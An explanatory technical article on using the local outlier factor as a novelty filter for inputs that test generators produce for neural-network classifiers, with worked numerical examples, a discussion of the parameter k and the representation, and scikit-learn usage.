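# Local outlier factor as a filter for generated neural-network test inputs

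## Why generated test inputs need checking

A neural network that classifies data such as images or sensor readings learns from labelled examples. Its developers usually measure its accuracy on examples held back from training, but these cover only the situations that somebody thought to collect. Researchers have built many test generators, which are programs that produce new inputs meant to expose errors in a network. These programs often produce inputs that no user would supply.

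One remedy is to compare each generated input with the training samples and discard any input that looks too different. The local outlier factor (LOF) can be used for this. It compares the density of the data around a point with the density around the point's nearest neighbours, so a point gets a high value if the data around it is much sparser than around its neighbours.

### How a generator finds a failure

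Most generators start from a seed, an input with a known label that the network predicts correctly. The generator alters the seed, feeds the result to the network and reports a failure if the prediction differs from the seed's label. It treats that label as correct for the altered input, although nobody has looked at the input yet. In software testing, the difficulty of knowing the right output for a new input is called the oracle problem, and testers usually avoid it by making only small alterations.

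Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, use a typical search. For an image $x$ their program computes

$$\text{fitness}(x) = \sigma_{\text{expected}}(x) - \max_{i \neq \text{expected}} \sigma_i(x)$$

where $\sigma_i(x)$ is the network's confidence in label $i$. A value near zero means that the expected label and its closest rival are almost tied, and a negative value means that the rival has won. The program keeps the images with the lowest fitness, alters them again, and stops when one drops below zero or the budget runs out. Nothing in the formula depends on what the image shows. If the expected label is 9, a grey smudge that the network reads as a 3 does as well as a perfectly legible 9 that the network reads as a 3.

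Some generators also aim to increase coverage, such as the share of the network's neurons that the tests activate. They define failure in much the same way. The generator in *Testing Neural Networks via Bayesian-Guided Exploration of Decision Landscapes* (2026) counts any change from the seed's prediction as a failure, whether or not the new prediction is wrong. The paper treats such changes as a sign of unstable decisions.

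### Why the network answers anyway

Ordinary programs can reject invalid inputs. For example, a square-root function for positive numbers should raise an exception when it receives a negative one. Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021), in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, describe the usual structure, in which the code first checks the input and then either runs its main logic or returns an error. A neural network seldom has such a check, and its possible outputs seldom include an error. It turns any array of numbers of the right size into one score per label. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, give the example of an animal classifier that returns the name of an animal when it receives a picture of a car.

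One might hope that the network would at least be unsure. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that for a very common family of networks the opposite happens. A ReLU network is built from units that pass positive values on and replace negative values with zero. Such a network cuts the space of inputs into finitely many regions, and within each region every label's score is a linear function plus a constant. Now take an input $x$ and multiply it by a growing factor $\alpha$. Past some point the scaled input stays in a single region for good, where the score of label $k$ is

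$$f_k(\alpha x) = \alpha\, V_k \cdot x + a_k$$

with $V_k$ and $a_k$ fixed. The label with the largest $V_k \cdot x$ pulls ahead of the others without limit, and the softmax step, which converts scores into confidences that add up to one, pushes its confidence towards 100%. This holds for almost every direction, under the mild condition that no two labels have the same linear part in a region.

The theorem needs inputs that can grow without bound, so it does not apply directly to images, whose pixel values are limited. Hein and colleagues note, though, that the same technique can in principle produce confident predictions on images too. A developer can avoid the behaviour the theorem describes by adding a suitably designed extra class to the network. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that this class comes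 to outweigh the original ones far from the training data.

Much larger models can answer questions about an input they were never given. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked frontier multimodal models about images without supplying them, and on average the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time. Models differ a good deal in how often they do this. In the no-image test of *OneScene-Bench* (2026), three vision-language models refused no questions, while Gemma-4-31B refused 293 of 300 questions about spatial reasoning but only 21 of 700 about counting.

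Some of the failures that a test generator reports are not failures of the network. A digit classifier must return one of ten digits even when the input is a smudge. No digit is correct for a smudge, so the answer is not a meaningful mistake, but the generator reports an error whenever it differs from the seed's label. The generator also reports an error when it has altered a 5 into a 6 and the network correctly reads a 6. People who reviewed misclassified images from the generator *DILLEMA* (2025) judged 82.7% of them valid, leaving about one in six that were not. Somebody has to sort these out by hand, and Dola and colleagues warn that developers who must check many worthless failures may stop using the tools.

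### Three ways to make an input

Generators differ mainly in what they edit, and each choice has its own way of leaving the task's domain.

The most direct method changes the input's numbers. DeepXplore, an early generator of this type, can brighten or darken a whole image or cover part of it with a patch of random pixels, while DLFuzz adds faint noise. Slight changes usually leave a picture legible. But the programs that Riccio and Tonella examined either set no limit or limited only the size of each change, so many small changes could add up to a large one. DeepXplore's lighting effect turned some seed images almost completely white or black.

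A generator can also produce impossible records when it changes tabular data. *Tutorials on Testing Neural Networks* (Berthier, Sun and colleagues, 2021) applies a generator called DeepConcolic to recordings from a smartphone worn at the waist. Each record consists of 561 numbers calculated from the phone's motion sensors, which the network uses to identify activities such as walking, climbing stairs or sitting. The numbers have particular meanings and obey constraints that nobody has written down, so changing only one of them may describe a movement that no human body could make.

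A generator can instead work through a generative model, which has learned to turn short lists of numbers into images resembling its training data. The space of those short lists is the latent space. Variational autoencoders learn it by compressing images and rebuilding them, generative adversarial networks by pitting an image maker against a network that tries to spot fakes, and diffusion models by removing noise step by step. The generator moves the latent vector $z$ and lets the model draw the result. In the search by Maryam and colleagues each move is

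$$z_{\text{new}} = z + \epsilon\,\delta$$

where $\epsilon$ is random noise and $\delta$ a step size that doubles whenever the search stalls. The program then clamps every component to the range observed while the model was being trained, because vectors outside that range tend to give unrealistic pictures.

Clamping does not prevent every bad input. A latent space can have gaps, and a vector in a gap may produce a picture that mixes parts of several objects without showing any recognisable one. A short step in latent space can also turn one digit into another, giving a picture that looks fine but shows the wrong digit. Some recent generators do not need an existing seed image. HyNeA, a diffusion-based generator that Weissl, Riccio and colleagues (2026) describe in *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation*, creates a first image from random noise and then adjusts an auxiliary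 network until the image causes the target failure. For photographs of objects and for road scenes, HyNeA accepts the first image if the network under test recognises the intended class in it, so the starting label depends partly on the output of the network being tested.

The remaining method edits a structured description of the input. DeepJanus stores a handwritten digit as a set of curves, moves the points that control them, and renders the curves as pixels again. Other programs vary the parameters of a simulator. A good description and sensible limits prevent most nonsensical inputs, but a crude description can produce inputs that are very different from real data. When Riccio and Tonella used DeepJanus on photographs of house numbers, it produced black-and-white outlines unlike any photograph in the collection. They found no workable description for everyday photographs.

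### In distribution, realistic, valid, label-preserving

People who complain about a bad test input may mean that it is out of distribution, unrealistic, invalid, or no longer fits its original label. An input is in distribution if the unknown probability distribution that supposedly produced the training samples could plausibly have produced it too. It is realistic if it looks or sounds as if it could be a genuine photograph or recording. Riccio and Tonella count an input as valid if a human who knows the domain can confidently give it a label from the task's own set. A modified input preserves its label if it still deserves the label of the input it came from.

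The literature does not always separate realism, validity and closeness to a reference input. Berthier and colleagues describe DeepConcolic's acceptance check in one place as testing whether an input is sufficiently realistic, and in another as testing whether it is close enough to a reference input. The survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) treats validity as having several dimensions and includes the average size of the alteration among its measures. Examples show that an input can have one of these properties without another.

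Riccio and Tonella mention a digitally altered picture of a dog that looks extremely unrealistic but is still recognisably an animal. It is a valid input for an animal classifier, and if the seed was a dog, it preserves the label too. They also mention a picture of a car that is as realistic as a photograph can be but invalid for the same classifier.

If a driving system's detector has the label "horse", a real photograph of a horse standing on a snowy motorway at night is realistic and valid. But a training set of ordinary daytime traffic may contain nothing like it, in which case the photograph is out of distribution. A tester would still very much want to keep it. Label preservation does not apply, because the photograph was not made from another image.

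Digits give the clearest examples of generators failing to preserve labels. Sinvad, a latent-space generator, started from house-number images showing a 5 and produced, among others, an image that people read as a 1. Such an image can be in distribution, realistic and valid, with only the generator's label being wrong.

A generated digit can also keep its label but fall outside the training distribution. Every image in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has a black background. If the background is made slightly grey, a person still reads the same digit, but no training image has a grey background. Sinvad again provides an example of the opposite, this time with photographs of everyday objects. Some of its images were patchworks of familiar textures. Two automatic detectors accepted them as in distribution, but people could find no real object in them.

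Researchers define validity differently. Weissl and colleagues asked people separately whether an image kept its label, how realistic it looked, and whether they were unable to decide. They regard a stylised or cartoon-like image as arguably not a valid test, even when the object in it is identifiable. Such an image is valid under Riccio and Tonella's definition. The stricter definition requires some realism, which may be more appropriate for a camera on a car than for a program that sorts drawings.

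### The argument for a novelty filter

A novelty score measures how much a new input differs from the training samples, and LOF is one such score. DeepConcolic has an optional LOF filter that stores a set of training samples, scores each generated input against them, and rejects the input if its score passes a threshold. Berthier and colleagues recommend the filter for requirements that a limit on distance from the seed cannot express, and give the smartphone data as an example. They see no such need for images because they consider any combination of pixel colours a valid image. This holds if "valid" means well formed, but most combinations are invalid noise by Riccio and Tonella's definition.

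The tutorial speaks of the filter as judging the plausibility of an input. To get from there to the conclusion that filtering makes for better tests takes four premises:

1. A low score means that the input lies near training samples in the chosen representation.
2. That nearness separates in-distribution from out-of-distribution inputs.
3. In-distribution inputs are valid tests.
4. Filtering keeps the failures that matter, even when the generator searches against the filter.

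The representation in premise 1 is the set of numbers the filter uses to measure distance. These could be pixels, the columns of a table, or a network's internal activations, and two inputs that are close in one representation may be far apart in another. Premise 2 is an inference from samples to the distribution they came from. The filter has only a finite set of examples, so a gap around a new point has to be evidence that the distribution has low density there, not just that the sample is small.

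Premise 3 moves the argument from statistics to the meaning of the input. Dola and colleagues take this step in their notation by using $V$ for both the valid inputs and the training distribution. Their reason is that developers expect a network to generalise to the distribution its training examples represent, and nobody can guarantee its accuracy outside it.

The failures that matter in premise 4 are valid, label-preserving inputs that the network misclassifies. A filter is of little use if it rejects these along with the nonsense. The clause about searching is included because the inputs a generator produces are not a random sample. DeepConcolic keeps accepted inputs that the network still labels correctly and may generate later inputs from them. It may also deliberately target ranges of internal values that no training sample produced. *Abstraction and Symbolic Execution of Deep Neural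 Networks with Bayesian Approximation* (2021), which describes the method behind one of DeepConcolic's search modes, reports that most of the misclassified inputs came from runs whose possible targets included such ranges. A generator can also use a density estimate as a guide. Dola and colleagues take theirs from a generative model instead of LOF, and their program adjusts an input to raise its estimated density while also meeting the original testing goal.

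## How the local outlier factor is computed

*LOF* (Breunig, Kriegel, Ng and Sander, 2000) introduced the score as a way to find odd records in databases. Most earlier methods divided records into outliers and the rest by one standard for the whole data set. The new score measures how odd each record is compared with the records around it. One test used 375 footballers from the 1998/99 season of the German league, described by games played, goals per game and position. The third strongest outlier was Hans-Jörg Butt, a goalkeeper who scored seven goals. The league's top scorer had 23, but no other goalkeeper had scored.

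### From distances to a score

The calculation needs a reference set $D$, a distance $d(p,o)$ between any two points, and a whole number $k$. It has four steps.

The k-distance of a point $p$, written $d_k(p)$, is the distance from $p$ to its $k$-th nearest point in $D$, excluding $p$ itself if it belongs to $D$. The neighbourhood $N_k(p)$ contains all other points in $D$ within that distance. It normally has $k$ members, though ties in distance can add more.

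The reachability distance of $p$ from a neighbour $o$ is the ordinary distance with a floor under it:

$$\text{reach}_k(p,o) = \max\{\,d_k(o),\; d(p,o)\,\}$$

The floor is the k-distance of $o$, not of $p$, so swapping the two points can change the result.

The local reachability density of $p$ is the inverse of its average reachability distance from its neighbours:

$$\text{lrd}_k(p) = \left(\frac{1}{|N_k(p)|}\sum_{o \in N_k(p)} \text{reach}_k(p,o)\right)^{-1}$$

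Finally, LOF divides the average density of the neighbours by the density of the point:

$$\text{LOF}_k(p) = \frac{1}{|N_k(p)|}\sum_{o \in N_k(p)} \frac{\text{lrd}_k(o)}{\text{lrd}_k(p)}$$

A point with half the density of its neighbours scores 2. A score below 1 means the point is in a denser area than its neighbours.

The floor in the second step smooths the score. *OPTICS-OF*, a 1999 forerunner by Breunig, Kriegel and colleagues, explains that distances between close points fluctuate by chance, and that the floor evens out the densities of points near each other. If a new point lands almost on top of a training point $o$, its raw distance from $o$ is nearly zero, which would suggest an enormous density. With the floor, the distance counts as $d_k(o)$, the same as for every other point within that distance of $o$. A larger $k$ raises the floor and smooths more.

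Points deep inside an even cluster score close to 1, and the proof is short. Suppose that all reachability distances within a cluster lie between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$. Take a point whose neighbours all belong to the cluster, and whose neighbours' neighbours do too. Every density in the formula then lies between $1/r_{\max}$ and $1/r_{\min}$, so

$$\frac{r_{\min}}{r_{\max}} \le \text{LOF}_k(p) \le \frac{r_{\max}}{r_{\min}}$$

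If the largest distance exceeds the smallest by 10%, the score falls between 0.91 and 1.1. The absolute size of the distances doesn't affect the score, so a point in the middle of a sparse cluster scores the same as one in the middle of a dense cluster.

### Ten training points

A filter for generated inputs uses LOF in novelty mode, where every neighbour comes from a fixed reference set of training samples. *Why Out-of-distribution Detection in CNNs Does Not Like Mahalanobis* (Szyc, Walkowiak and Maciejewski, 2021) describes the procedure. The program first calculates and stores the density of every training sample. For each new input, it then finds the nearest training samples, calculates the input's density, and divides the neighbours' average density by the input's density.

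Ten numbers on a line are enough to follow the arithmetic. The training points are 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, which form a dense group, and 10, 11, 12, 13 and 14, which form a sparse one. With $k = 2$, the two new points below need the stored densities of only four training points:

| Training point | Two nearest others | k-distance | Reachability distances | Average | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
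| 0.3 | 0.2 and 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 and 0.2 | 0.15 | 6.67 |
| 0.4 | 0.3 and 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 and 0.2 | 0.15 | 6.67 |
| 13 | 12 and 14 | 1 | 1 and 2 | 1.5 | 0.667 |
| 14 | 13 and 12 | 2 | 1 and 2 | 1.5 | 0.667 |

The floor makes a difference for 0.3. Its distance from 0.4 is only 0.1, but 0.4 has a k-distance of 0.2, so 0.2 counts.

Now take the new point 0.8. Its nearest training points are 0.4 and 0.3, at distances of 0.4 and 0.5. Both distances exceed the floors, so they stand. The average is 0.45 and the density is $1/0.45 = 2.22$. Both neighbours have a density of 6.67, which gives

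$$\text{LOF}_2(0.8) = \frac{6.67}{2.22} = 3.0$$

The new point 15 has 14 and 13 as its neighbours. Its distance from 14 is 1, but the floor raises this to 2, and its distance from 13 is 2 anyway. The average is therefore 2 and the density 0.5, and

$$\text{LOF}_2(15) = \frac{0.667}{0.5} = 1.33$$

So 0.8 looks much odder than 15, although 0.8 is only 0.4 away from a training point and 15 is a full 1.0 away.

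With a threshold of 1.5, the filter rejects 0.8 and accepts 15. One can also work out how far a new point may stray from each group before the filter rejects it. For a point $0.4 + t$ just outside the dense group, with $t$ no larger than 0.2, the two reachability distances are 0.2 and $t + 0.1$. The score is

$$\frac{(0.2 + t + 0.1)/2}{0.15} = 1 + \frac{t}{0.3}$$

which reaches 1.5 at $t = 0.15$. The sparse group is an exact copy of the dense one at ten times the scale. The score of $14 + t$ is therefore $1 + t/3$ for $t$ up to 2, and the accepted margin is 1.5.

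Breunig and colleagues proved a bound that explains this. The score of any point is at least the smallest reachability distance from the point to its neighbours divided by the largest reachability distance from those neighbours to their own neighbours. It is at most the largest reachability distance from the point to its neighbours divided by the smallest from those neighbours to theirs. For the point 0.8, these limits are $0.4/0.2 = 2$ and $0.5/0.1 = 5$. The bound depends only on ratios of distances, so stretching a whole region tenfold does not change its scores.

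### Relative density and absolute density

LOF compares densities and does not estimate how probable an input is. A small deviation from the training data is enough for rejection where the data are dense, while much larger deviations are accepted where the data are sparse. For example, if a driving system's training set has thousands of similar daytime scenes and a few scattered night scenes, an LOF filter could reject a slightly unusual daytime picture and accept a night picture that differs far more from anything in the set. A tester may want the night picture accepted, but the filter has the fewest examples to base its decisions on where the data are sparse.

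The simplest alternative is to use the distance to the $k$-th nearest training point as the score. Anderberg, Bailey and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensionality-Aware Outlier Detection*, point out that this score is global and carries the units of the distance, whereas LOF is a ratio without units. Another alternative is kernel density estimation, which places a small bump of width $h$ on each of the $n$ training points and adds the bumps up:

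$$\hat{p}(x) = \frac{1}{nh}\sum_{i=1}^{n} K\!\left(\frac{x - x_i}{h}\right)$$

Here $K$ is the shape of the bump, usually a bell curve. The result estimates the probability density itself, so a low value marks an unusual point. The three methods give the following values for four new points, with $h = 0.5$ and a bell curve for the kernel estimate:

| New point | LOF, $k=2$ | Distance to second neighbour | Kernel density |
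|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 3.00 | 0.5 | 0.197 |
| 7 | 2.33 | 4 | 0.000000001 |
| 12.5 | 0.83 | 0.5 | 0.099 |
| 15 | 1.33 | 2 | 0.011 |

Both alternatives reverse LOF's ranking of 0.8 and 15 for any choice of $k$ or $h$. For every $i$ from 1 to 10, 0.8 is closer to its $i$-th nearest training point than 15 is to its own. Any score that depends only on these distances and gets worse as they grow is therefore better for 0.8 than for 15.

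It is also hard to set a single threshold on plain distance that suits both groups. A threshold strict enough to reject 0.8 also rejects every new point inside the sparse group, because the second neighbour there is always at least 0.5 away. A threshold loose enough to accept 15 also accepts points near the dense group up to 2.3, which is 19 times that group's spacing beyond its edge. Breunig and colleagues developed LOF to handle a similar example, with a lone point beside a dense cluster and a second, looser cluster elsewhere.

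LOF handles the point 7 less well. No training point lies within 3 of it, and both alternatives rank it as by far the most unusual of the four. LOF gives it a lower score than 0.8 because its nearest neighbours, 10 and 11, are widely spaced. With a threshold of 1.5, LOF still rejects 7, but with a threshold of 2.5 it would accept 7 and reject 0.8.

Benchmarks show the same trade-off. *ADBench*, which compared 14 detectors on 57 data sets, found no overall winner. According to the summary in *We Need to Rethink Benchmarking in Anomaly Detection* (2025), *ADBench*'s controlled experiments favoured LOF for local anomalies, which are unusual only compared with their neighbours, and nearest-neighbour distance for global ones. *Unsupervised anomaly detection algorithms on real-world data* (2023) ranked LOF among the worst methods overall but among the best on the twelve data sets with local anomalies.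 This suggests that LOF is most useful for filtering out generated test inputs that fall just outside dense regions of the data. If a generator mostly produces noise far from all the data, nearest-neighbour distance should do at least as well.

Kernel density estimates can also be made relative, by dividing the estimates around a point by the estimate at the point. *A Local Density-Based Approach for Local Outlier Detection* (2016) defines such a score and proves that it tends to 1 for any point drawn from the same continuous distribution as the data, as the number of samples grows and $k$ stays fixed. The limit is the same in the thin tail of the distribution as at its peak, so with enough data the score doesn't separate rare points from common ones. The theorem is about that score and not LOF, but it shows how little a relative score has to do with probability.

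LOF measures density as the inverse of the distance to a point's neighbours. In a space of $m$ dimensions, though, the volume of a ball grows with the $m$-th power of its radius, so the true density around a point falls with the $m$-th power of that distance. The two measures agree in one dimension, but among evenly spread points in ten dimensions, a distance ratio of 1.33 corresponds to roughly an 18-fold drop in density. Anderberg and colleagues restore the exponent, using an estimate of the dimension around each neighbour.

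### Why the reference set should stay fixed

Breunig and colleagues designed LOF to detect outliers within one data set, where every point is both a candidate outlier and a possible neighbour of the others. According to *Novelty and Outlier Detection*, a guide for the Python library scikit-learn, these outliers must not form a dense cluster, because the methods assume that outliers lie in sparse regions. In novelty mode, new inputs may form a dense cluster as long as the training data are sparse there.

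Generated inputs often come in clusters, since a generator that has found one failure tends to produce many variants of it. Suppose it produces 3, 3.1 and 3.2, all invalid. Their LOF scores against the ten training points are 17.7, 18.3 and 19.0, so the filter rejects them. If the program instead adds all three to the reference set before calculating LOF, each has the other two as its nearest neighbours. Their scores fall to 0.88, 1.33 and 0.88, and all three pass.

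It takes three of them because $k$ is 2. With only 3 and 3.1 in the set, each has one close neighbour, its second neighbour is in the dense group, and both score about 9.3. In general, a tight group needs at least $k + 1$ members for every member's $k$ nearest neighbours to be inside the group. *OPTICS-OF* contains a similar case with $k = 10$. Two points close to each other but far from everything else scored 5.4 and 6.3, the highest in their part of the data. A looser group of outlying points nearby scored only 1.7 to 2.4, with the lowest score at its centre.

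The effect can be severe in larger experiments. In *Hierarchical Reference Sets for Robust Unsupervised Detection of Scattered and Clustered Outliers*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) built two data sets whose only outliers were compact groups. One had 1,000 normal points and two groups of 100 outliers, and the other had 266 normal points and two groups of 26. Each method's score was the probability that it ranks a random outlier above a random normal point, so guessing scores 0.5. LOF scored 0.49 and 0.59, even with an automatic choice of $k$. Nearest-neighbour distance was erratic, scoring 0.13 and 0.82. It has the same weakness when $k$ is small, because each outlier in a tight group then has close neighbours. *Theoretical Investigation on Inductive Bias of Isolation Forest* (2025) derives how far away a group must be for nearest-neighbour distance to detect it.

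These results are a reason to keep generated inputs out of the reference set, but they are not evidence against novelty mode. DeepConcolic's filter avoids the problem as long as nobody adds the accepted inputs to its stored training samples.

Adding only accepted inputs to the reference set would also be unsafe. The point 0.55 scores exactly 1.5 and is the farthest point beyond the dense group that the filter accepts. Adding 0.55 to the reference set moves the limit to 0.71. If 0.71 is then added as well, the point 0.8 scores 1.2, down from 3.0 at the start, even though it is no closer to any training sample.

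Keeping the reference set fixed does not help if the training data already contains outliers. Three corrupted records at 3, 3.1 and 3.2 would give new inputs near them low outlier scores, just as the generated inputs did. The scikit-learn guide therefore describes novelty detection as a method for training data without outliers.

Novelty mode also gives misleading scores when a developer uses it to check the filter on its own training data. The reference page for scikit-learn's *LocalOutlierFactor* warns that a training point submitted as if it were new becomes one of its own neighbours. For example, the point 0.4 has a LOF of 1.25 within the original ten, but 1.0 when submitted again. The library stores the correct training scores separately.

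### Small k, large k and repeated samples

The two new points from the example get quite different scores as $k$ changes:

| $k$ | LOF of 0.8 | LOF of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 3.0 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

At $k = 5$ the filter stops working. Each group has only five points, so the fifth neighbour of any training point lies in the other group, at least 9.6 away. All the floors are therefore at least 9.6. For any new point between 0 and 5, they exceed the real distances to its neighbours, so the point scores exactly 1 even if it is far from both groups. A group needs more than $k$ members before new points can stand out against it, which matters for rare classes and rare situations in a training set.

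A very small $k$ makes the score noisy. When Breunig and colleagues drew points from a bell-shaped distribution, the spread of the scores stabilized only once $k$ reached about 10. With smaller $k$, some points scored well above 1 even in evenly distributed data, where nothing should count as an outlier. A filter would wrongly reject in-distribution inputs with such scores.

Scores need not rise or fall steadily as $k$ increases. In another of the paper's examples, clusters of 10, 35 and 500 points lie in the same plane. The 10 points are strong outliers for $k$ between 10 and 35. The 35 points look normal until $k$ reaches 45, when their neighbourhoods begin to include points from the largest cluster. Whether 35 similar points count as a small cluster or a batch of outliers depends on the application, and the choice of $k$ determines how LOF treats them. The authors suggest calculating LOF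 for a range of $k$ values, starting between 10 and 20, and ranking each point by its highest score. The top of the range should be the size of the largest group that would still count as outliers. In novelty mode, group size matters only for stray groups in the training data, because generated inputs cannot be one another's neighbours.

Most users pick a single value of $k$. Szyc and colleagues kept scikit-learn's default of 20 after finding that $k$ hardly affected detection on their fairly large image data sets. Other researchers tie $k$ to the number of samples $n$. *Comparison of Outlier Detection Algorithms on String Data* (2026) lists $0.03n$ and a constant 30 among the rules in use, which give 300 and 30 for 10,000 samples, and reports the criticism that such rules lack justification. It also describes a method that chooses $k$ so that points and their neighbours get similar scores.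 Zhang and colleagues used a method from this family in the experiment where LOF did little better than guessing, so choosing $k$ automatically does not solve the problem of clustered outliers.

Programs differ in whether $k$ includes the point itself. The LOF in the data-analysis library *ELKI* stopped including it from version 0.7.0, according to the library's 2019 manual. The R package documented in Hahsler's *Local Outlier Factor Score* does include it, so a setting of 3 there corresponds to $k = 2$ here. The difference is small at $k = 20$ but would be noticeable when reproducing the ten-point example.

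Repeated samples cause a more serious problem. If a training point has at least $k$ exact copies besides itself, all its reachability distances are zero and its density is infinite. Suppose that the training set contained 0.4 three times. A new point at 0.41 would have the copies as its neighbours and would get an infinite score, as would a new point even closer to 0.4. Software may replace the infinity with a very large number, but this does not help much. A GitHub contributor described a case where the copies received a density of $10^{10}$ and ordinary values close to them were scored as extreme outliers. The proposed fix raised $k$ above the number of copies of the most frequent value. A new input identical to the copies has an undefined score, because it is infinity divided by infinity. Hahsler's program sets such scores to 1, on the grounds that a place with so many points is dense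 enough.

Tabular data with few or coarsely rounded columns can easily contain this many copies. Breunig and colleagues propose counting only neighbours at different positions, so that $k$ refers to distinct points. Either this or deleting the duplicates before fitting makes the densities finite, but the score then no longer reflects how often a record occurs.

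## Fitting the filter and choosing its threshold

To fit an LOF filter, a developer first splits the genuine data into two parts. The program looks for neighbours among the reference samples. The calibration samples stay out of the reference set and help to choose the threshold. The program then fits LOF to the reference samples, scores each generated input against them, and rejects the inputs that score too high. With the Python library scikit-learn, this takes five lines:

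```
lof = LocalOutlierFactor(n_neighbors=20, novelty=True)
lof.fit(reference)
genuine = np.sort(-lof.score_samples(calibration))
threshold = genuine[math.ceil((len(genuine) + 1) * 0.95) - 1]
keep = -lof.score_samples(generated) <= threshold
```

The code uses minus signs because the library reverses the sign of LOF. The fourth line sets a threshold that about 95% of genuine inputs should pass. The choice of samples in `reference` and the numbers used to represent them mostly determine what the filter can detect.

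### Reference samples

Berthier and colleagues fitted DeepConcolic's filter on 3,000 training samples from the smartphone data, although they used 7,724 to build a coverage measure for the same network. A smaller set saves time, because the program has to search it for every generated input. A random draw thins out all regions of the data about equally, so the density ratios change little, but it can leave too few examples of rare situations. A kind of movement with 40 examples among the 7,724 would have about 16 among the 3,000, which is too few for the filter to detect strange inputs nearby when $k = 20$. Drawing a minimum number from each class protects rare classes, but not rare situations that nobody has labelled.

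A random split can also produce a bad threshold. The smartphone data come from 30 people, so a random split would put records of the same person into both parts. The calibration samples would then lie unusually close to the reference samples and get low scores, which would make the threshold too strict for a new user. Holding out all of a person's records avoids this, as does holding out whole recordings when the data are video frames.

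A developer can fit one LOF model to all classes or a separate model to each. A single model accepts any input that resembles the training samples of some class, so it would accept a clear 6 that the generator made from a 5. A model fitted only to 5s might reject that 6, so using separate models also provides a rough check that the generator preserved the label.

With a separate model for each class, the program has to choose which class to compare an input with. The seed's label is a sensible choice, but using the network's prediction could filter out the failures that the tester is looking for. If the network misclassifies a legible 9 as a 3, the program would compare the 9 with the training 3s and could reject it as an outlier.

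If each class has its own model, each class needs more than $k$ samples. If a class has fewer than $k$, scikit-learn uses all of them as neighbours. Every new input then has the same neighbourhood, so the score is no longer local.

### Representation and distance

Using raw pixels requires no extra model, but pixel distance has little to do with meaning. For example, if a digit image has 28 by 28 pixels with values from 0 for black to 1 for white, brightening the whole image by 0.1 moves it by a Euclidean distance of at most $\sqrt{784 \times 0.1^2} = 2.8$. Turning ten black pixels white moves it by $\sqrt{10} = 3.2$. The two distances are similar, but the brighter image still shows the same digit, whereas changing ten pixels may be enough to close a loop and make a different one.

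Tabular data need scaling, or the column with the largest numbers will dominate the distances. A common method is to subtract each column's mean and divide by its standard deviation. Coding categories as integers can also distort the distances. If a program codes five colours as 0 to 4, colour 0 is closer to colour 1 than to colour 4, even though the order is arbitrary.

With many columns, a filter can miss a single absurd value. Suppose that a table has $m$ independent columns, each with a standard deviation of 1. The squared distance between two genuine records then averages $2m$. Moving one column of a typical record by $\delta$ standard deviations adds about $\delta^2$ to its squared distance from the others, so its score becomes roughly

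$$\sqrt{\frac{2m + \delta^2}{2m}}$$

With a threshold of 1.5, the filter rejects the record only when $\delta^2$ exceeds $2.5m$, which for 561 columns means a change of about 37 standard deviations. The real smartphone columns are correlated, which brings neighbours closer together and makes the filter more sensitive, but a single column still has little influence among so many. This matters for DeepConcolic, which has a search mode that changes as few columns as possible. In one run with the LOF filter on, the first two accepted inputs each differed from a genuine record in a single column. Checking every column against its permitted range would catch many absurd values that LOF misses.

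By default, DeepConcolic's filter uses the cosine distance:

$$d(x,y) = 1 - \frac{x \cdot y}{\lVert x\rVert\,\lVert y\rVert}$$

Berthier and colleagues consider cosine distance suitable for such records because it depends only on the angle between them, not their magnitude. Multiplying every value in a record by ten therefore does not change its score. If a developer used cosine distance for images, the filter could not reject an image for being almost black when the generator had darkened every pixel by the same factor.

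A threshold of 1.5 is stricter with cosine distance than with Euclidean distance between the same records scaled to equal length, because cosine distance grows with the square of the angle when angles are small. An input scores about 1.5 if the angles between it and its neighbours are 1.22 times as large as those between the neighbours and their own neighbours, since $1.22^2 \approx 1.5$.

Another option is to compress each input into a short code with an autoencoder and apply the filter to the codes. Distances between codes tend to reflect larger features such as shape. However, the filter cannot detect anything the encoder discards, so a strange object may get an ordinary code. A large difference between the input and its reconstruction can reveal some of these cases. If the generator produces its images with the same autoencoder, using codes from the range seen in training, checking the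 codes adds little.

The tested network also provides a compact representation in the activations of its last hidden layer, from which it calculates the label scores. Software for this kind of filter includes the explanation library tint, which has a class that fits LOF in novelty mode to embeddings (a model's internal representations of its inputs), with $k = 20$ by default.

Judging test inputs by the tested network's own activations is circular, though. If the network gives a smudge nearly the same activations as a training image of a 3, it will label the smudge a 3, and the filter will accept the smudge as an ordinary input. A legible digit that exposes a real weakness in the network may have unusual activations, and the filter may then reject it.

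A filter based on the tested network's activations could also work against DeepConcolic's search for internal values that no training sample produced, because it would tend to reject inputs that produce such values. The LOF filter in the smartphone example can accept these inputs because it compares the records themselves. Using activations from a separately trained network would avoid the direct dependence on the tested network, though two networks that learned from the same data may share some mistakes.

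### The scikit-learn convention

Scikit-learn reverses the sign of LOF so that larger scores mean more ordinary points. Its documentation gives an example with the numbers -1.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 101.1 and $k = 2$, where 101.1 scores -73.4 and the other three score between -0.98 and -1.04.

For new inputs, the method `score_samples` returns the negated LOF. `decision_function` subtracts the cut-off, `offset_`, from this score, so that negative results mark outliers. `predict` returns -1 for an outlier and 1 for any other input. The cut-off is -1.5 by default, so an input with a LOF of exactly 1.5 still passes. The point 15 from the ten-point example has a LOF of 1.33, so the three methods return -1.33, 0.17 and 1. For the point 7, with a LOF of 2.33, they return -2.33, -0.83 and -1.

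The `contamination` setting replaces the default cut-off with a quantile of the training scores. A value of 0.1 places the cut-off so that about 10% of the training samples should score above it. In the example, eight of the ten training points have a LOF of 1.25 and the other two have 0.67, so the cut-off would be 1.25. The filter would then reject the point 15, which passes by default. Because of the ties, no training point scores above the cut-off, although a value of 0.1 should make one of the ten an outlier.

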